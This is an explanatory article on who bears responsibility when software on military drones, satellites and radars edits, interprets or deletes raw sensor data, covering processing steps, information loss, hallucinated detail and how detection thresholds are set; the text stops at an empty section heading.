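# Responsibility for automated processing of raw sensor data at the point of collection in military operations

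## What raw sensor data are and why they are processed on the platform

Armed forces watch roads, coasts, airspace and radio traffic with cameras, radars, sonars and receivers. The drones, ships, aircraft, satellites and fixed posts that carry these sensors are called platforms. For a long time, a sensor's output went to people, who looked at it and reported what they saw. Computers on the platform now do a growing share of that work before anyone sees the data. On-board processing, also called edge processing, is everything done to the data on the platform before they are transmitted or stored for people to use. The software can edit the data (change the values), interpret them (attach a meaning) or discard them. If the result is wrong and someone dies, an investigator has to work out which people contributed, and most of them will have been far from the scene.

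In a hypothetical but fairly ordinary case, a small drone films a road at dusk. Its software finds a shape in the picture, draws a box round it and sends the box to a headquarters with a position, a time and the label "military vehicle". The drone's recorder holds only twenty minutes of video, so half an hour later new footage has overwritten the video of the road. An officer reading the message then has no video to check the label against.

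Nobody decided at that moment that the object on the road was a military vehicle. Months earlier, however, someone had drawn up the list of labels and thereby decided how a pickup truck with a gun mount would be classified. Someone had also set the threshold score above which the software reports a find, and someone had accepted a recorder of that size. A commander sent the drone to that road, and the officer at headquarters chose to believe the message.

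### How raw is "raw"?

Raw sensor data are the measurements a sensor produces before software has corrected, compressed, selected or interpreted them. Hardly anyone ever sees raw data in this strict sense, because even the first picture a camera produces is the result of several calculations. A camera's detector is a grid of cells that turn light into electric charge. Some cells are dead and others read too bright, so electronics inside the camera subtract the known errors and fill in the dead cells from their neighbours. In most colour cameras each cell measures only one colour, so the electronics also estimate the other two.

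Compression makes the image differ further from what the detector recorded. *Using the h.264 standard might not be the best idea*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, describes how H.264, a common video format, stores a full image only occasionally and builds the frames in between from it.

Even space agencies, which have had to be careful about this vocabulary, don't agree on it. CEOS, in *Processing Levels*, reserves "raw data" for telemetry as it arrives from the satellite, and places Level 0 one step above it. NASA, in *Data Processing Levels*, describes Level 0 as "unprocessed", although software has already removed duplicates and communications headers by then. A table in the PDS Small Bodies Node's *NASA and CODMAC Processing Levels for Science Data Sets* compares NASA's scale with another, which calls the same Level 0 data "edited".

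In that table, Level 1A data may have been calibrated reversibly, while the change made at Level 1B is irreversible. For someone trying to find out later what the detector measured, this difference matters much more than whether the file was called raw.

Military usage is even looser. The UK Ministry of Defence, in *Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* (2023), allows that raw data "may have been subject to" some initial processing, and defines them as data that need more work before a person or another machine can use them. That is a sensible working definition for a headquarters, but it means that an engineer and an intelligence officer can both refer to "the raw video" and mean different files.

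### From a question to a report

The same British document sets out the ordinary chain of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), which is the organised business of watching with sensors and getting the results to whoever needs them. It has five parts:

- Tasking turns a commander's question into a job for a particular sensor.
- Collection gathers the data.
- Processing puts the data into a usable format.
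- Exploitation draws meaning from them.
- Dissemination gets the result to its users.

The parts can overlap or run at the same time. The U.S. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 2-0, Intelligence* (2023) divides the chain differently, grouping processing with exploitation and separating both from a later stage in which analysts weigh the new information against every other source.

The UK Ministry of Defence divides exploitation into extracting an object from the data, with a degree of confidence attached, and putting that object in context. In its example, an operator observes a tank moving south, knows that friendly troops are a kilometre further south, and concludes that the tank is advancing on them and is a threat. The operator extracts an object by identifying the tank, then uses context to judge it a threat. By this standard, the label in the drone case is the first half of exploitation,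 not processing. Trained people used to do this work, which the phrase "on-board processing" somewhat obscures.

With the early Predator drone, that person sat on the ground. An older U.S. Air Force document hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes a radio link that carried full-colour and infrared video to the ground control station at 30 frames a second, out to about 100 nautical miles. Larger aircraft can carry their own analysts. Other analysts work in ground stations in the theatre of operations, or much further away through "reachback", in which data are sent to specialists outside the theatre. In all these arrangements, someone could look at the picture before writing the report.

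Human analysts also discarded sensor data. The UK Ministry of Defence concedes that under the traditional model most data end up deleted or unused, especially data that a sensor picked up incidentally and that answered no formal request. But analysts at least had the chance to see footage before throwing it away, and a drone that overwrites its video removes that chance.

In describing the analytical method that British defence prefers for the future, the same doctrine note states that nobody can judge the value of data at the point of collection, because the question that makes them valuable may come later. Software that deletes data at that point makes such a judgement. The note comes closest to reconciling this view with such deletion when it calls for rigorous triage where bandwidth is short.

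### Why the work moves on board

The reason suppliers emphasize most for processing data on the platform is limited bandwidth. According to Dell Technologies' *Architecting the Sovereign Edge* (2026), a single 4K camera stream needs 25 megabits per second, while Link 16, the main radio network allied forces use to exchange tactical data, carries about 115 kilobits per second. The stream needs more than 200 times the network's capacity.

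Dell sells computers for on-board work, and comparing 4K video with Link 16 favors its case. Link 16 divides each second into 128 time slots, which its users share. At 115 kilobits per second, each slot holds about 900 bits, which suits short messages about positions and tracks. It was not designed for video, and a drone can be useful without 4K. In a test that Intelsat (2023) describes, a very small aircraft antenna sent full-motion high-definition video over one of the company's satellites at 3.9 megabits per second, and the old Predator link ran at 4.5. Intelsat also has a product to sell, but its figure at least comes from an actual transmission. Link 16 still can't carry video at these rates, since one stream would need about 34 to 39 times its capacity.

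| What is sent | Rate | Multiple of Link 16 (about 115 kbit/s) |
|---|---|---|
| One 4K stream (Dell Technologies) | 25 Mbit/s | about 217 |
| Predator video link (FAS) | 4.5 Mbit/s | about 39 |
| HD video in a satellite test (Intelsat) | 3.9 Mbit/s | about 34 |

Video can leave an aircraft by other routes, as the satellite test shows, but every additional camera competes for the same links. In a paper for the U.S. Air Force's staff college in the 2016 academic year, Baghal argued that satellite capacity had not kept pace with the data new sensors produce, and named the Predator and Reaper drones as major users of that capacity.

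The platform sends a description of the sensor data instead of the data themselves. Dell gives the example of a thermal camera whose output of several gigabits is reduced to a kilobit feed of boxes, confidence scores and track identifiers. The company correctly calls this extraction of relevant information rather than compression. The drawback is that a receiver cannot use this information to reconstruct the original picture, even approximately, as it could with compressed video.

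An enemy who can jam the link can cut analysts off from the sensor, however much bandwidth the link normally has. *COTS edge AI accelerators* (Military Embedded Systems, 2026) adds cyberattack and delay to the weaknesses of off-board processing. Delay matters far more for some uses than for others. Dell calculates that a missile at ten times the speed of sound covers 680 metres during a 200-millisecond round trip to a distant data centre. The same delay would hardly matter for a message about a truck on a road.

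In April 2025, Ryan Blakeney proposed "Edge ISR" in the journal *Over the Horizon* as a response to jamming. He argues that American forces spent twenty years fighting insurgents who could not disrupt their communications, and that they still habitually assume a clear radio spectrum. Against an equal opponent, he says, the link to the rear becomes unreliable. He cites Russian disruption of the Starlink satellite service in Ukraine as evidence that no system is immune. He concludes that forward units should be able to task their own sensors, exploit the results and act on them without help from the rear.

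Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed aircraft that accompany crewed fighters, would do much of the sensing. They would carry automatic target recognition, and Blakeney says they could find a target, attack it and assess the damage. He would keep a mixed arrangement where the link works some of the time, and leave complex analysis to specialists in the rear.

Blakeney writes in a personal capacity, and he overstates how naive existing doctrine is. The U.S. Air Force already asked in 2023 for intelligence communications that survive attack, and the UK Ministry of Defence lists electromagnetic attack among the main limits on ISR. But he seems right in his core argument that, if the link is down, either the platform interprets the data or nobody does until it returns. The article doesn't discuss wrong identifications, even though a unit cut off from the rear has also lost contact with the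 people most likely to notice them.

His proposal also supports processing data on board because transmitting reveals a position. He imagines troops carrying drones in their backpacks. The drones identify enemy targets by computer vision without depending on a radio link, which gives enemy listeners less to detect. They then send their findings in a narrow beam to avoid revealing where the troops are. A short message suits this much better than continuous video.

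The last reason is a shortage of people. In a paper on good practice in intelligence, the Joint Chiefs of Staff treat the capacity to process and exploit data as a limited resource that commanders must ration by priority, as they do sensors. The UK Ministry of Defence points out in a note that a linguist can analyse only one conversation at a time, while software could analyse many at once. It also expects machines to identify objects faster and more accurately than people. The greater speed is easy to believe, but the note includes no test results to support the forecast of greater accuracy.

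These pressures are already shaping equipment. *Sensor fusion meets edge computing for real-time ops* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026), which relies mostly on suppliers' statements, reports that learned models now reduce noise, detect objects, classify targets and track movement within the same signal and image processing systems. It also reports that airborne systems filming wide areas increasingly detect changes on board so that they can send less data. More efficient chips have helped, and according to Military Embedded Systems, the newer accelerators perform tens of trillions of operations a second on less than ten watts, while a graphics processor might draw more than 30 or 40.

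### Operators, commanders, engineers

Three groups of people are involved in the example of the drone on the road. The operator runs the platform or sensor during the mission, or receives its output. The commander orders the mission, accepts its risks and decides on the use of force. The engineer, in uniform or working for a contractor, designs, trains, configures or updates the software. U.S. Air Force doctrine gives combatant commanders authority over which collection requirements come first and what guidance the sensors work under. But with on-board processing, the engineer makes some of the choices that shape a report, and may never learn that the mission took place.

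One of these people can be responsible in several senses. Causal responsibility means having contributed to the outcome, whether or not the contribution was a fault. The engineer who picked the training images and the operator who pointed the camera both have it. Role responsibility is a duty that comes with a post, such as testing the software or checking a report before passing it on, and a person holds it before anything goes wrong. Legal responsibility is what the law can assign to a person, a company or a state. Moral responsibility means that it is fair to blame the person, which usually requires that they knew or should have known what might happen and could have acted otherwise.

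A person can be responsible in one sense but not in another. An engineer may have caused an error that no careful engineer would have foreseen, and a commander may have to account for a report that she had no means of checking. The commander is then accountable, which means that she has to explain what happened and bear the consequences.

All of this applies whether or not a weapon is attached. The UK Ministry of Defence lists support to operations, intelligence and targeting as the outputs of ISR, and the same detection can serve any of them. If the software feeds a weapon directly, a false alarm (a report of an object that isn't there) can lead to deaths within minutes, and the law on attacks applies at once. If it serves only intelligence, a miss (a real object that goes unreported) can still lead a convoy to take the wrong road. Someone may have to answer for the error in either case,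 and the two uses are hard to keep separate over time. A label that enters a database in March as background information can help to select a target in June, when the video no longer exists and the entry may look like any other.

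## What the on-board software does to the data

One frame of the drone's video of the road at dusk goes through about nine steps before an officer reads the message. The order of the steps varies by system. *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction* (Goudemant, Bobey and colleagues, 2026) describes a satellite chain in which software corrects the image, cuts it into square tiles, runs a ship detector on each tile, joins the results and then selects what to store and send. A drone might instead compress the video for its recorder and run the detector on a separate copy. Whether anyone can undo a step therefore depends on whether its arithmetic is reversible and whether the platform still holds the input data.

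| Step | In | Out | Edit, interpret or discard | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Detector readings | Corrected image | Edit | Mostly, if the correction values survive |
| Noise removal | Corrected image | Smoother image | Edit | No |
| Compression | Image | Smaller file | Lossless: none; lossy: edit and discard | Lossless yes, lossy no |
| Detection | Image | Boxes with scores | Interpret; discard what scores too low | No |
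| Tracking | Boxes from successive frames | Tracks with position and speed | Interpret and edit | Only with the original boxes |
| Classification | Image inside a box | Label with a score | Interpret | No |
| Fusion | Results from several sensors | One combined track | Interpret and edit | Only with the separate inputs |
| Transmission | Results | Message | Discard what the format has no room for | Not by the receiver |
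| Deletion | Stored data | Free space | Discard | No |

### From the detector to the message

Calibration can usually be undone. If a cell reads too high by an offset *o* and responds with a gain *g*, the software computes (reading − *o*) / *g*, and anyone who has the offsets and gains can reverse the calculation. This doesn't work if a reading hit the end of the scale or the software filled in a value for a dead cell.

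Reducing the number of brightness levels can do more damage. Before training their detector, Goudemant and colleagues converted 16-bit images, which can hold 65,536 levels, to 8 bits, which hold 256. They scaled each scene between its 2nd and 98th brightness percentiles, which turned pixels below that range black and pixels above it white. This could erase the outline of a dark truck on dark asphalt in the dusk frame.

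Simple noise removal replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, or of the same pixel in successive frames. Values of 10 and 20 average to 15, and so do 14 and 16, so the original values cannot be recovered from the average alone. Random noise tends to cancel out while large objects remain, but an object only a pixel or two across can disappear too.

Lossless compression preserves every value exactly, but it doesn't shrink the data much. According to Goudemant and colleagues, it takes about 4 to 5 bits per pixel with CCSDS 122.0, a compression standard for satellites, so a 12-bit image shrinks by a factor of 2.5 to 3. A later standard, CCSDS 123.0-B-2, shrinks the data more by allowing small errors. *Compress-Align-Detect* (2025) finds that this standard performs poorly at very low data rates, which are attractive when the images are used only to detect change.

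Radar satellites have used lossy compression on board for over three decades. In block-adaptive quantization (BAQ), software divides the radar echo into blocks and rounds each value to a coarse scale based on the signal strength in its block. Even the Level-0 file, which a radar engineer would call raw, contains these rounded values. Chrabot (2026) points out in *Task-Based Evaluation of Raw Radar Data Compression* that the Level-0 data he took from the European radar satellite Sentinel-1 had already gone through a refined version of BAQ.

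Chrabot, who works for the company Signal Current, tested compression methods by running the same automatic detector on radar images before and after compression, rather than by the usual measure of how closely the result resembles the original. To pass, a method had to keep at least 90 percent of the original detections and add new ones equal to no more than 10 percent of the original number. On a one-metre-resolution image from an Umbra satellite, JPEG2000 compression to 2 bits per sample kept enough of the original detections to pass, at 91 percent, but added about 150 new ones for every 100 in the original, 15 times the limit.

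Chrabot had no surveyed list of real targets, so his figures measure agreement with the detector's own earlier output, including its false alarms. He also retracts a claim in earlier versions of his paper that the safe data rate for Sentinel-1 was well below the rate the satellite uses. In the corrected result, no method he tried could compress the Sentinel-1 scene below the 5.22 bits per sample at which it arrived and still pass. According to eoPortal's *Onboard Data Processing*, a reference page last updated in September 2025, BAQ and a variant that uses AI can shrink data up to about 100 times without losing relevant information. That is hard to reconcile with Chrabot's results, and "relevant" has little meaning unless the user of the data is specified.

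Detection is the first step at which the software interprets the data. A common radar detector compares the power *P* in one cell of the image with the average power *μ* in the cells around it, and reports the cell if *P* > *αμ*. Chrabot averaged 416 surrounding cells and used a factor *α* of about 9.3, so that one empty cell in ten thousand would be reported by chance. One of his scenes had 22 million cells, which would produce about 2,200 false detections even if the background were uniform.

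A learned detector for camera images scores each candidate box and drops those below a set threshold. To fit their detector onto a chip intended for space, Goudemant and colleagues had to convert its internal numbers to 8-bit integers, and they left the threshold at 0.30. On the same test images, which held about 1,600 vessels, misses rose from 267 to 394 while false alarms fell from 236 to 198. The converted model gave most vessels a lower score, so more fell below the threshold. An engineer can therefore change what reaches the operator by moving the software to a new chip.

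Classification gives each detected object a label from a fixed list. In the same test the list had 43 entries, and about one detected vessel in seven got the wrong type. The software removed overlapping boxes only within each type, so a single ship could remain in the results twice, labelled as two different types. The drone's label "military vehicle" also comes from a list. If the engineers provided no "unknown" category, an object that fits none of the entries still gets one of those labels.

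Tracking links the boxes from successive frames to one moving object. Many trackers first predict where the object should be and then correct the prediction:

new position = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction)

*K* lies between 0 and 1 in the simplest case. When the measurements are poor, the tracker uses a small *K* and stays close to its prediction. When the truck passes behind trees and there is no measurement, the tracker can use the prediction alone. The message may then contain a position where no sensor detected anything, in the same format as a measured one.

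Fusion combines the results of several sensors. On the F-35 fighter, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics, mission computers merge data from the radar, the electro-optical sensors and the communication, navigation and identification systems into a single picture for the pilot. A second sensor can add information that the first did not capture. But unless the computers also store the separate inputs, nobody can work out afterwards whether an identification came from the radar, a camera or a radio signal.

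Goudemant and colleagues specify a message with only 65 bits per detection: 40 for two corners of the box, 6 for the type, 8 for the score and 11 for the number of the tile. It has no room for the second most likely type or for a warning that the picture was blurred.

Most of the information lost in on-board processing can be recovered while the platform still stores the original frame, because an analyst who doubts a label can request the frame. The loss becomes permanent once the recorder overwrites the frame, even if the engineers accepted that loss because the original was still available.

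### What later analysis cannot recover

Information theory sets a limit on what anyone can do with the output. Let X be the scene, Y the raw data and Z the processed data. The mutual information I(X;Y) measures, in bits, how much Y reduces uncertainty about X. If the software computes Z from Y without any other access to the scene, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

By the data-processing inequality, the processed data, Z, can't hold more information about the scene than the raw data did. If the processing removed information, later analysis cannot recover it from Z alone.

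The proof is short. The information that Y and Z together hold about X can be split in two ways, as I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z) or as I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y). The last term is zero, because Z adds nothing for someone who already has Y. It follows that

I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

The term I(X;Y|Z) is the loss, meaning the additional information about the scene that someone who already has the processed version could get from the raw data. For an investigator who has only the drone's message, this is what the missing video would add.

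Suppose the vehicle on the road is equally likely to be an army truck, an armoured car, a farm pickup or a delivery van. Raw data clear enough to distinguish all four hold 2 bits of information about which it is, but a message with only the label "military" or "civilian" holds at most 1 bit. An investigator can get the missing information from a witness or another sensor, but not from the message.

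Processing loses no relevant information if it is reversible, or if what it removes has no bearing on what the user wants to know about the scene. For example, the software can discard pixels that show only waves if the images will only be used to count ships, but not if someone later has to search them for a swimmer.

Processing the data on the platform can be useful. Turgeman and Tirer (2025) show in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* that processing can help a real classifier, which has to learn from a limited number of examples, although an ideal classifier, which knows the true probability of each label for every possible image, never gains from it.

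In the model, the data are points in *d*-dimensional space, each belonging to one of two classes. The classifier estimates the centre of each class from *N* training examples and assigns a new point to the nearer centre. In the formula for its error, every term that contains *d* is divided by *N* or *N*². Reducing the number of dimensions while preserving the distance between the centres therefore lowers the error for any finite *N*, though this advantage disappears with unlimited examples.

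The model is far simpler than a video of a road, though the two also found similar trends when they removed noise from standard test images before classifying them. Cleaning the dusk frame first may well improve the detections, which is a good reason to process a copy of it. Deleting the original needs a separate justification, based on limited storage or bandwidth.

### Detail that nobody measured

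A model trained on many images adds knowledge of what roads and trucks usually look like, but no new information about the particular road in the frame. Learned noise removal and super-resolution, which computes a finer image from a coarse one, use that knowledge to fill gaps. So does generative compression, which sends a very short code that a model at the receiving end turns into a matching picture. The result can contain sharp, plausible detail that the sensor never measured. Researchers call such detail a hallucination.

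*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) explains why better training can't fully prevent hallucinations. The measurement is y = f(x) + e, where x is the true scene, f is what the sensor does to it and e is noise. In the simplest case, where f is linear, some details *d* leave almost no trace in the measurement, so f(*d*) ≈ 0 and the scenes x and x + *d* produce nearly the same y. For instance, if a sensor averages sixteen small squares into one pixel, any pattern within the sixteen that averages to zero is lost.

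A reconstruction method receives only the measurement y and must estimate the scene from it. If two realistic scenes both fit y and differ by a distance D, the estimate must be at least D/2 away from one of them. This limit applies to every possible method.

The team tested the idea on images from the European satellite Sentinel-2, using 179 pairs of a fine image with 2.5-metre pixels and a coarse one with 10-metre pixels. They changed a detail in a fine image, then removed any part of the change that would have been visible at 10 metres. In one example, the change turned buildings in good condition into buildings in bad condition. The altered image still looked realistic and matched the same coarse image, so no method could tell from the coarse image alone which condition the buildings were in, which is what an officer needs to know when assessing whether a strike damaged a building.

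The team tried to erase a group of houses in the same way but only managed to blur them. The houses left a trace in the 10-metre data, so a method that stays consistent with its input has to put something similar there, and a user can trust that part of the picture. These examples were chosen by hand, so they prove that such errors are possible but don't show how often they occur.

The rate at which sharpening software hallucinates detail is hard to measure. *Hallucination Score* (2025) counts detail as hallucinated if it could not plausibly fit the coarse image, or if it differs from the true detail in a way that people recognize as anomalous. This is almost the opposite of what military use requires, because a false detail that looks normal can score low, and an analyst has no reason to question it. *VHA* (Ryou, Ha and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what an analyst needs, because it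 uses a vision-language model to check whether the true image supports the content of the sharpened one. However, this check requires the true image, which is available in a laboratory but not on a mission.

In the best-known case of invented detail, the computer scientist David Kriesel found in 2013 that certain Xerox machines changed numbers in the documents they scanned. *A New Source of Data Errors* (Higham, 2014) reports an example in which many 6s came out as 8s. The machines used a compression method called JBIG2. *Amazing Xerox scanner flaw can mangle numbers in your documents* (Cluley) relays Kriesel's explanation that the software built a dictionary of small image patches and reused a stored patch wherever the original looked similar enough. Xerox first told customers that the factory settings were safe. Kriesel then reproduced the fault on those settings, according to Slashdot's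 *Xerox Confirms To David Kriesel Number Mangling Occuring On Factory Settings*. The wrong digits were sharp, so a reader had no visible reason to doubt them.

Hofer and Böhme (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions*, expect the same kind of problem from compression with generative models. They define a miscompression as a decompressed detail that looks flawless but has a different meaning from the original, and they classify miscompressions that alter symbols as high-impact. A changed letter on a vehicle's number plate would be an example.

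Some evidence suggests that generative compression has little effect on object detection. *A PPO-Based Bitrate Allocation Conditional Diffusion Model for Remote Sensing Image Compression* (2026) reports a test of detectors on drone images before and after compression. For one off-the-shelf detector, the ratio for vehicles fell from 0.99 to 0.98. For a version trained on drone images, the ratio for buildings fell from 1.02 to 1.00. The average difference over the whole test was about 0.02. This is encouraging if the task is to find buildings and vehicles. But a ratio above 1 suggests that the figures compare total counts, in which an invented building can offset a lost one. A damaged building that looked intact after compression would also still count as a building.

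All of these experiments used civilian images or documents. They show what errors the methods can produce, but not how many military platforms use generative reconstruction.

### Systems that select data on board

Lossy radar compression and the F-35's sensor fusion are in regular service. It is less clear whether on-board change detection is too in wide-area motion imagery systems, which film a large area continuously with an array of high-resolution cameras. Military & Aerospace Electronics reports it in such systems, but gives no error rates and doesn't establish whether Constant Hawk, its example, has it.

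Much of the value of such film comes from reviewing it later. After a bomb has gone off, analysts can trace a vehicle back to where it came from, provided the film still exists. If the platform kept only tracks and changes, they can follow only the movements the software detected at the time.

Sending only detections is easiest for a camera that searches the sea, because nearly every pixel shows water. The system can send each vessel's position and heading, an application that eoPortal describes for ship detection in general, or add a small picture. Goudemant and colleagues calculated the trade-offs of sending less data in these ways.

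The study used 68 satellite scenes of harbours, canals and busy coasts, in which an expert had marked the vessels. After training the detector, it measured the detector's errors on 894 test tiles and extrapolated them to the full scenes. For this evaluation, it lowered the detector's threshold from 0.30 to 0.10, which reduced misses but increased false alarms.

| What the satellite sends | Data per average scene | Vessels lost |
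|---|---|---|
| Only a record of each detection | 0.004 MB | 17% |
| A small picture of each detection | 37 MB | 17% |
| Every tile with at least one detection | 374 MB | 2% |
| Whole scene, background compressed 20 times | 100 MB | 0% |
| Whole scene, background compressed 4 times | 353 MB | 0% |
| Whole scene | 1,304 MB | 0% |

In a harbour, sending whole tiles saves many vessels that the detector missed, because another vessel in the same tile triggers the transmission. On the open sea, where a tile usually holds one vessel, sending tiles would lose about as many vessels as sending small pictures. The zeros for the compressed background mean only that the satellite sent some pixels of every vessel. For 17 percent of the vessels, those pixels lie in the compressed part of the image with no box around them. The compression factors are assumptions, and nobody checked whether a person could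 still find a small boat after compression by a factor of 20.

The team justifies the low threshold by arguing that a missed vessel can't be recovered, whereas a false alarm only uses bandwidth. This is true for a satellite's data budget. At that threshold, however, a quarter of the records describe vessels that aren't there, and an officer who receives only the records has no image to check them against. The detector also ignores everything that isn't a vessel, and the team concedes that other users may need what it drops, such as images of damaged buildings. The team tested the detector on a development board, using images already corrected on the ground, and has not flown it.

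The European Space Agency's ΦSat-1, a small satellite launched in September 2020, carried a neural network called CloudScout to filter out cloudy images before transmission. An earlier satellite, NASA's EO-1, launched in 2000 and later ran software that detected clouds and scheduled follow-up images. According to *The Φ-Sat-1 mission* (Giuffrida, Fanucci and Meoni, 2021), ΦSat-1 was the first satellite to select images on board with a deep neural network on a dedicated chip.

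*CloudScout* (Giuffrida, Diana and colleagues, 2020) gave the filter's error rates before launch. The filter, a neural network, had to discard an image if clouds covered at least 70 percent of it. The mission required at least 85 percent accuracy and allowed no more than 1.2 percent of all images to be wrongly discarded. To meet the 1.2 percent limit, the engineers doubled the penalty in training for calling a clear image cloudy.

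The camera had not yet taken any pictures, so the network's developers trained and tested it on 21,546 converted Sentinel-2 images, plus a copy of each with added noise. The network classified 92 percent of images correctly. It wrongly discarded 1.03 percent of all images and let through cloudy ones that made up another 6.8 percent.

The filter would have thrown away about one in 60 of the images worth keeping, and about one in 30 of the images it threw away would have been worth keeping. These figures probably overstate the filter's accuracy. The abstract says they come from the test set, but the results section says the filter was run on the entire dataset, which includes the images used for training.

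The network misclassified 8 of 24 difficult images containing salt lakes, ice or snow. It would have sent six cloudy images and discarded two usable ones. In one of the usable images, which showed the Aral Sea, clouds covered 35 percent of the scene, but the network mistook the ice for more cloud and wrongly put the probability of "cloudy" at 99 percent.

The engineers acknowledge that a yes-or-no filter discards whole images, including parts that people on the ground might have recovered with slower methods. They suggest blanking out only the cloudy areas instead. Intel, which supplied the chip, reports that, as a sensible precaution, the satellite at first saved every image along with the filter's decision so that the team on the ground could compare them. Once a filter starts deleting images, that comparison is no longer possible.

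The successor, ΦSat-2, has been in orbit since August 2024. eoPortal describes the purpose of both missions but gives no error rates for the newer one. It also lists commercial satellites with on-board AI. Planet Labs equips its Pelican imaging satellites with an NVIDIA chip and offers near-real-time analysis to customers that include defence users. ICEYE is developing AI to process radar data on its satellites. eoPortal repeats ICEYE's aim of sending less data while maintaining quality but does not report how much the software misses or deletes, so for now this remains a supplier's claim.

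## Who sets the threshold for what is kept and reported

Someone had to choose the cut-off in each of these satellite filters: 70 percent cloud for CloudScout and a score of 0.10 for the ship detector. More data on clouds or ships would not have settled either number, because a good threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error would do as well as on how reliable the detector is. Engineers can measure reliability, but weighing the harms is a matter of judgement.

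### What a missed vehicle costs

Suppose the software computes a probability *p* that an image shows a military vehicle. If it reports the vehicle, the report is a false alarm with probability 1 − *p*, at a cost C_fa. If it reports nothing, it misses a real vehicle with probability *p*, at a cost C_miss. Reporting has the lower expected cost when

(1 − *p*) × C_fa < *p* × C_miss

which is the same as

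*p* > C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss)

This applies a general principle from *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which is to choose the answer with the lowest expected cost. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.01, and the software should report a vehicle even when it is very probably not there. If a miss is only 4 times as bad, the threshold is 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 is right only if the two errors are equally bad.

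By the same rule, a threshold *t* implies that one miss is as bad as (1 − *t*)/*t* false alarms. Goudemant and colleagues lowered their threshold from 0.30 to 0.10. If their detector's scores were true probabilities, the old threshold implied that missing a vessel was as bad as about 2.3 false alarms, and the new one implied that it was as bad as 9.

That assumption often fails. *To do or not to do* (2021) points out that the rule needs calibrated probabilities, so about a fifth of the images scored 0.2 must actually show a vehicle. A score that only ranks images by likelihood isn't enough. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) cites earlier work in which the link between costs and the best threshold did not always hold in practice. Engineers can instead try many thresholds on labelled examples and keep the one with the lowest total cost,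 a method that *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes. They still need to know the costs and to have labelled examples that resemble the mission's data.

The harm from an error also depends on how the report is used. An analyst who can see the image can dismiss a false alarm in seconds. If the report goes straight to a weapon, a false alarm may kill a family in a pickup truck, so the threshold should be close to 1. The same detector on the same drone therefore needs different thresholds for watching a road and for attacking targets on it.

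### A hundred thousand tiles

In an invented example, a platform cuts its images into 100,000 tiles, of which 100 show a military vehicle. The engineers can choose between two settings. Setting A finds 90 percent of the vehicles and wrongly reports 1 percent of the empty tiles, while setting B finds 70 percent and wrongly reports 0.1 percent.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 90 | 70 |
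| Misses | 10 | 30 |
| False alarms | 999 | about 100 |
| Share of reports that are right | about 8% | about 41% |

An analyst would probably prefer B. At half a minute per report, A's reports take about nine hours to check and B's take less than an hour and a half. B's reports are also right five times as often. But the analyst's screen doesn't show the 20 extra vehicles that B misses. They are discovered only if another source detects them or someone audits the discarded tiles.

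B produces 899 fewer false alarms than A but misses 20 more vehicles, which is about 45 fewer false alarms for each additional miss. A is the better setting if a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, but B is much better if a miss is 4 times as harmful. The share of correct reports is not enough to choose between the settings, because it leaves out misses.

That share also varies by location. If only 10 of the 100,000 tiles showed a vehicle, setting A would produce 9 hits and about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1 percent of its reports would be right. An officer might conclude that the software had broken, even though its error rates had not changed.

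A better detector can reduce both missed targets and false reports. *Machine Learning Models for Improved Tracking from Range-Doppler Map Images* (2024) compared a neural network with a traditional radar test on maps of range and speed. When both were set to find the same share of targets, about 96 percent of the network's reports were correct, compared with 3.5 percent of the traditional test's. Someone still has to set the better detector's threshold, but the trade-off between the two errors is smaller.

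### Radar made this choice before AI

Radar systems have selected detections automatically since long before neural networks were trained to do so. In *An Introduction to Radar Sliding Window Detectors*, Weinberg (2017), of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, credits a 1968 paper with the pioneering work on the constant-false-alarm-rate (CFAR) rule.

A fixed threshold would produce a flood of false alarms whenever the sea got rough, because waves also reflect the radar beam. The CFAR rule, which Chrabot's detector also used, avoids this by tying the threshold to the average noise in *N* nearby cells. The software usually skips the tested cell's immediate neighbours, since a large target can spill into them. In symbols:

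threshold = *a* × (average noise)

If the noise follows an exponential distribution, the chance that an empty cell exceeds τ times the sum of its *N* neighbours is (1 + τ)^(−*N*). The designer sets this equal to the acceptable false-alarm probability, P_fa, and solves for τ. Because the rule uses the average rather than the sum, *a* equals *N* times τ:

*a* = *N*(P_fa^(−1/*N*) − 1)

For *N* = 16 and P_fa = 0.0001, *a* is about 12.5. Chrabot's factor of 9.3 comes from the same formula with 416 cells. More cells give a steadier estimate of the noise, so the threshold can be lower for the same false-alarm rate.

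The formula gives the multiplier only after someone has chosen the false-alarm probability, P_fa, which here is 0.0001. Weinberg explains that designers put the false-alarm rate first because a sudden rise in false alarms confuses operators and can make them miss real targets, so a small, predictable loss of detection is acceptable. His equations can be used to calculate that loss for a fluctuating target whose average echo is 20 times as strong as the clutter, the unwanted reflection from waves or ground. With 16 cells and a P_fa of 0.0001, the radar detects the target about 56 percent of the time, and allowing ten times as many false alarms raises this to about 67 percent. Whoever sets the false-alarm limit therefore also accepts the missed targets that result from it, but doesn't have to state how serious a miss would be.

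*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* explains that in fraud detection, different classifiers held to the same false-alarm limit end up with different thresholds, and so with different implied trade-offs between false alarms and missed fraud, even though the task is the same. A software update can therefore change the weight implicitly given to a missed vehicle relative to a false alarm while the written requirement stays the same.

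The false-alarm rate stays at its design value only while the neighbouring cells resemble the tested one. In Weinberg's simulations, it fell below that value as stronger clutter entered the window, then jumped above it once the clutter reached the tested cell. Near a coast, this could mean extra misses on one side of the boundary and extra false alarms on the other. A second strong target in the window also raises the average, so one ship can hide another. A common variant replaces the average with one value from the ranked list of neighbours. The designer can choose which one according to how many other targets to expect, which builds a guess about future traffic into the radar.

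### When the rule comes from examples

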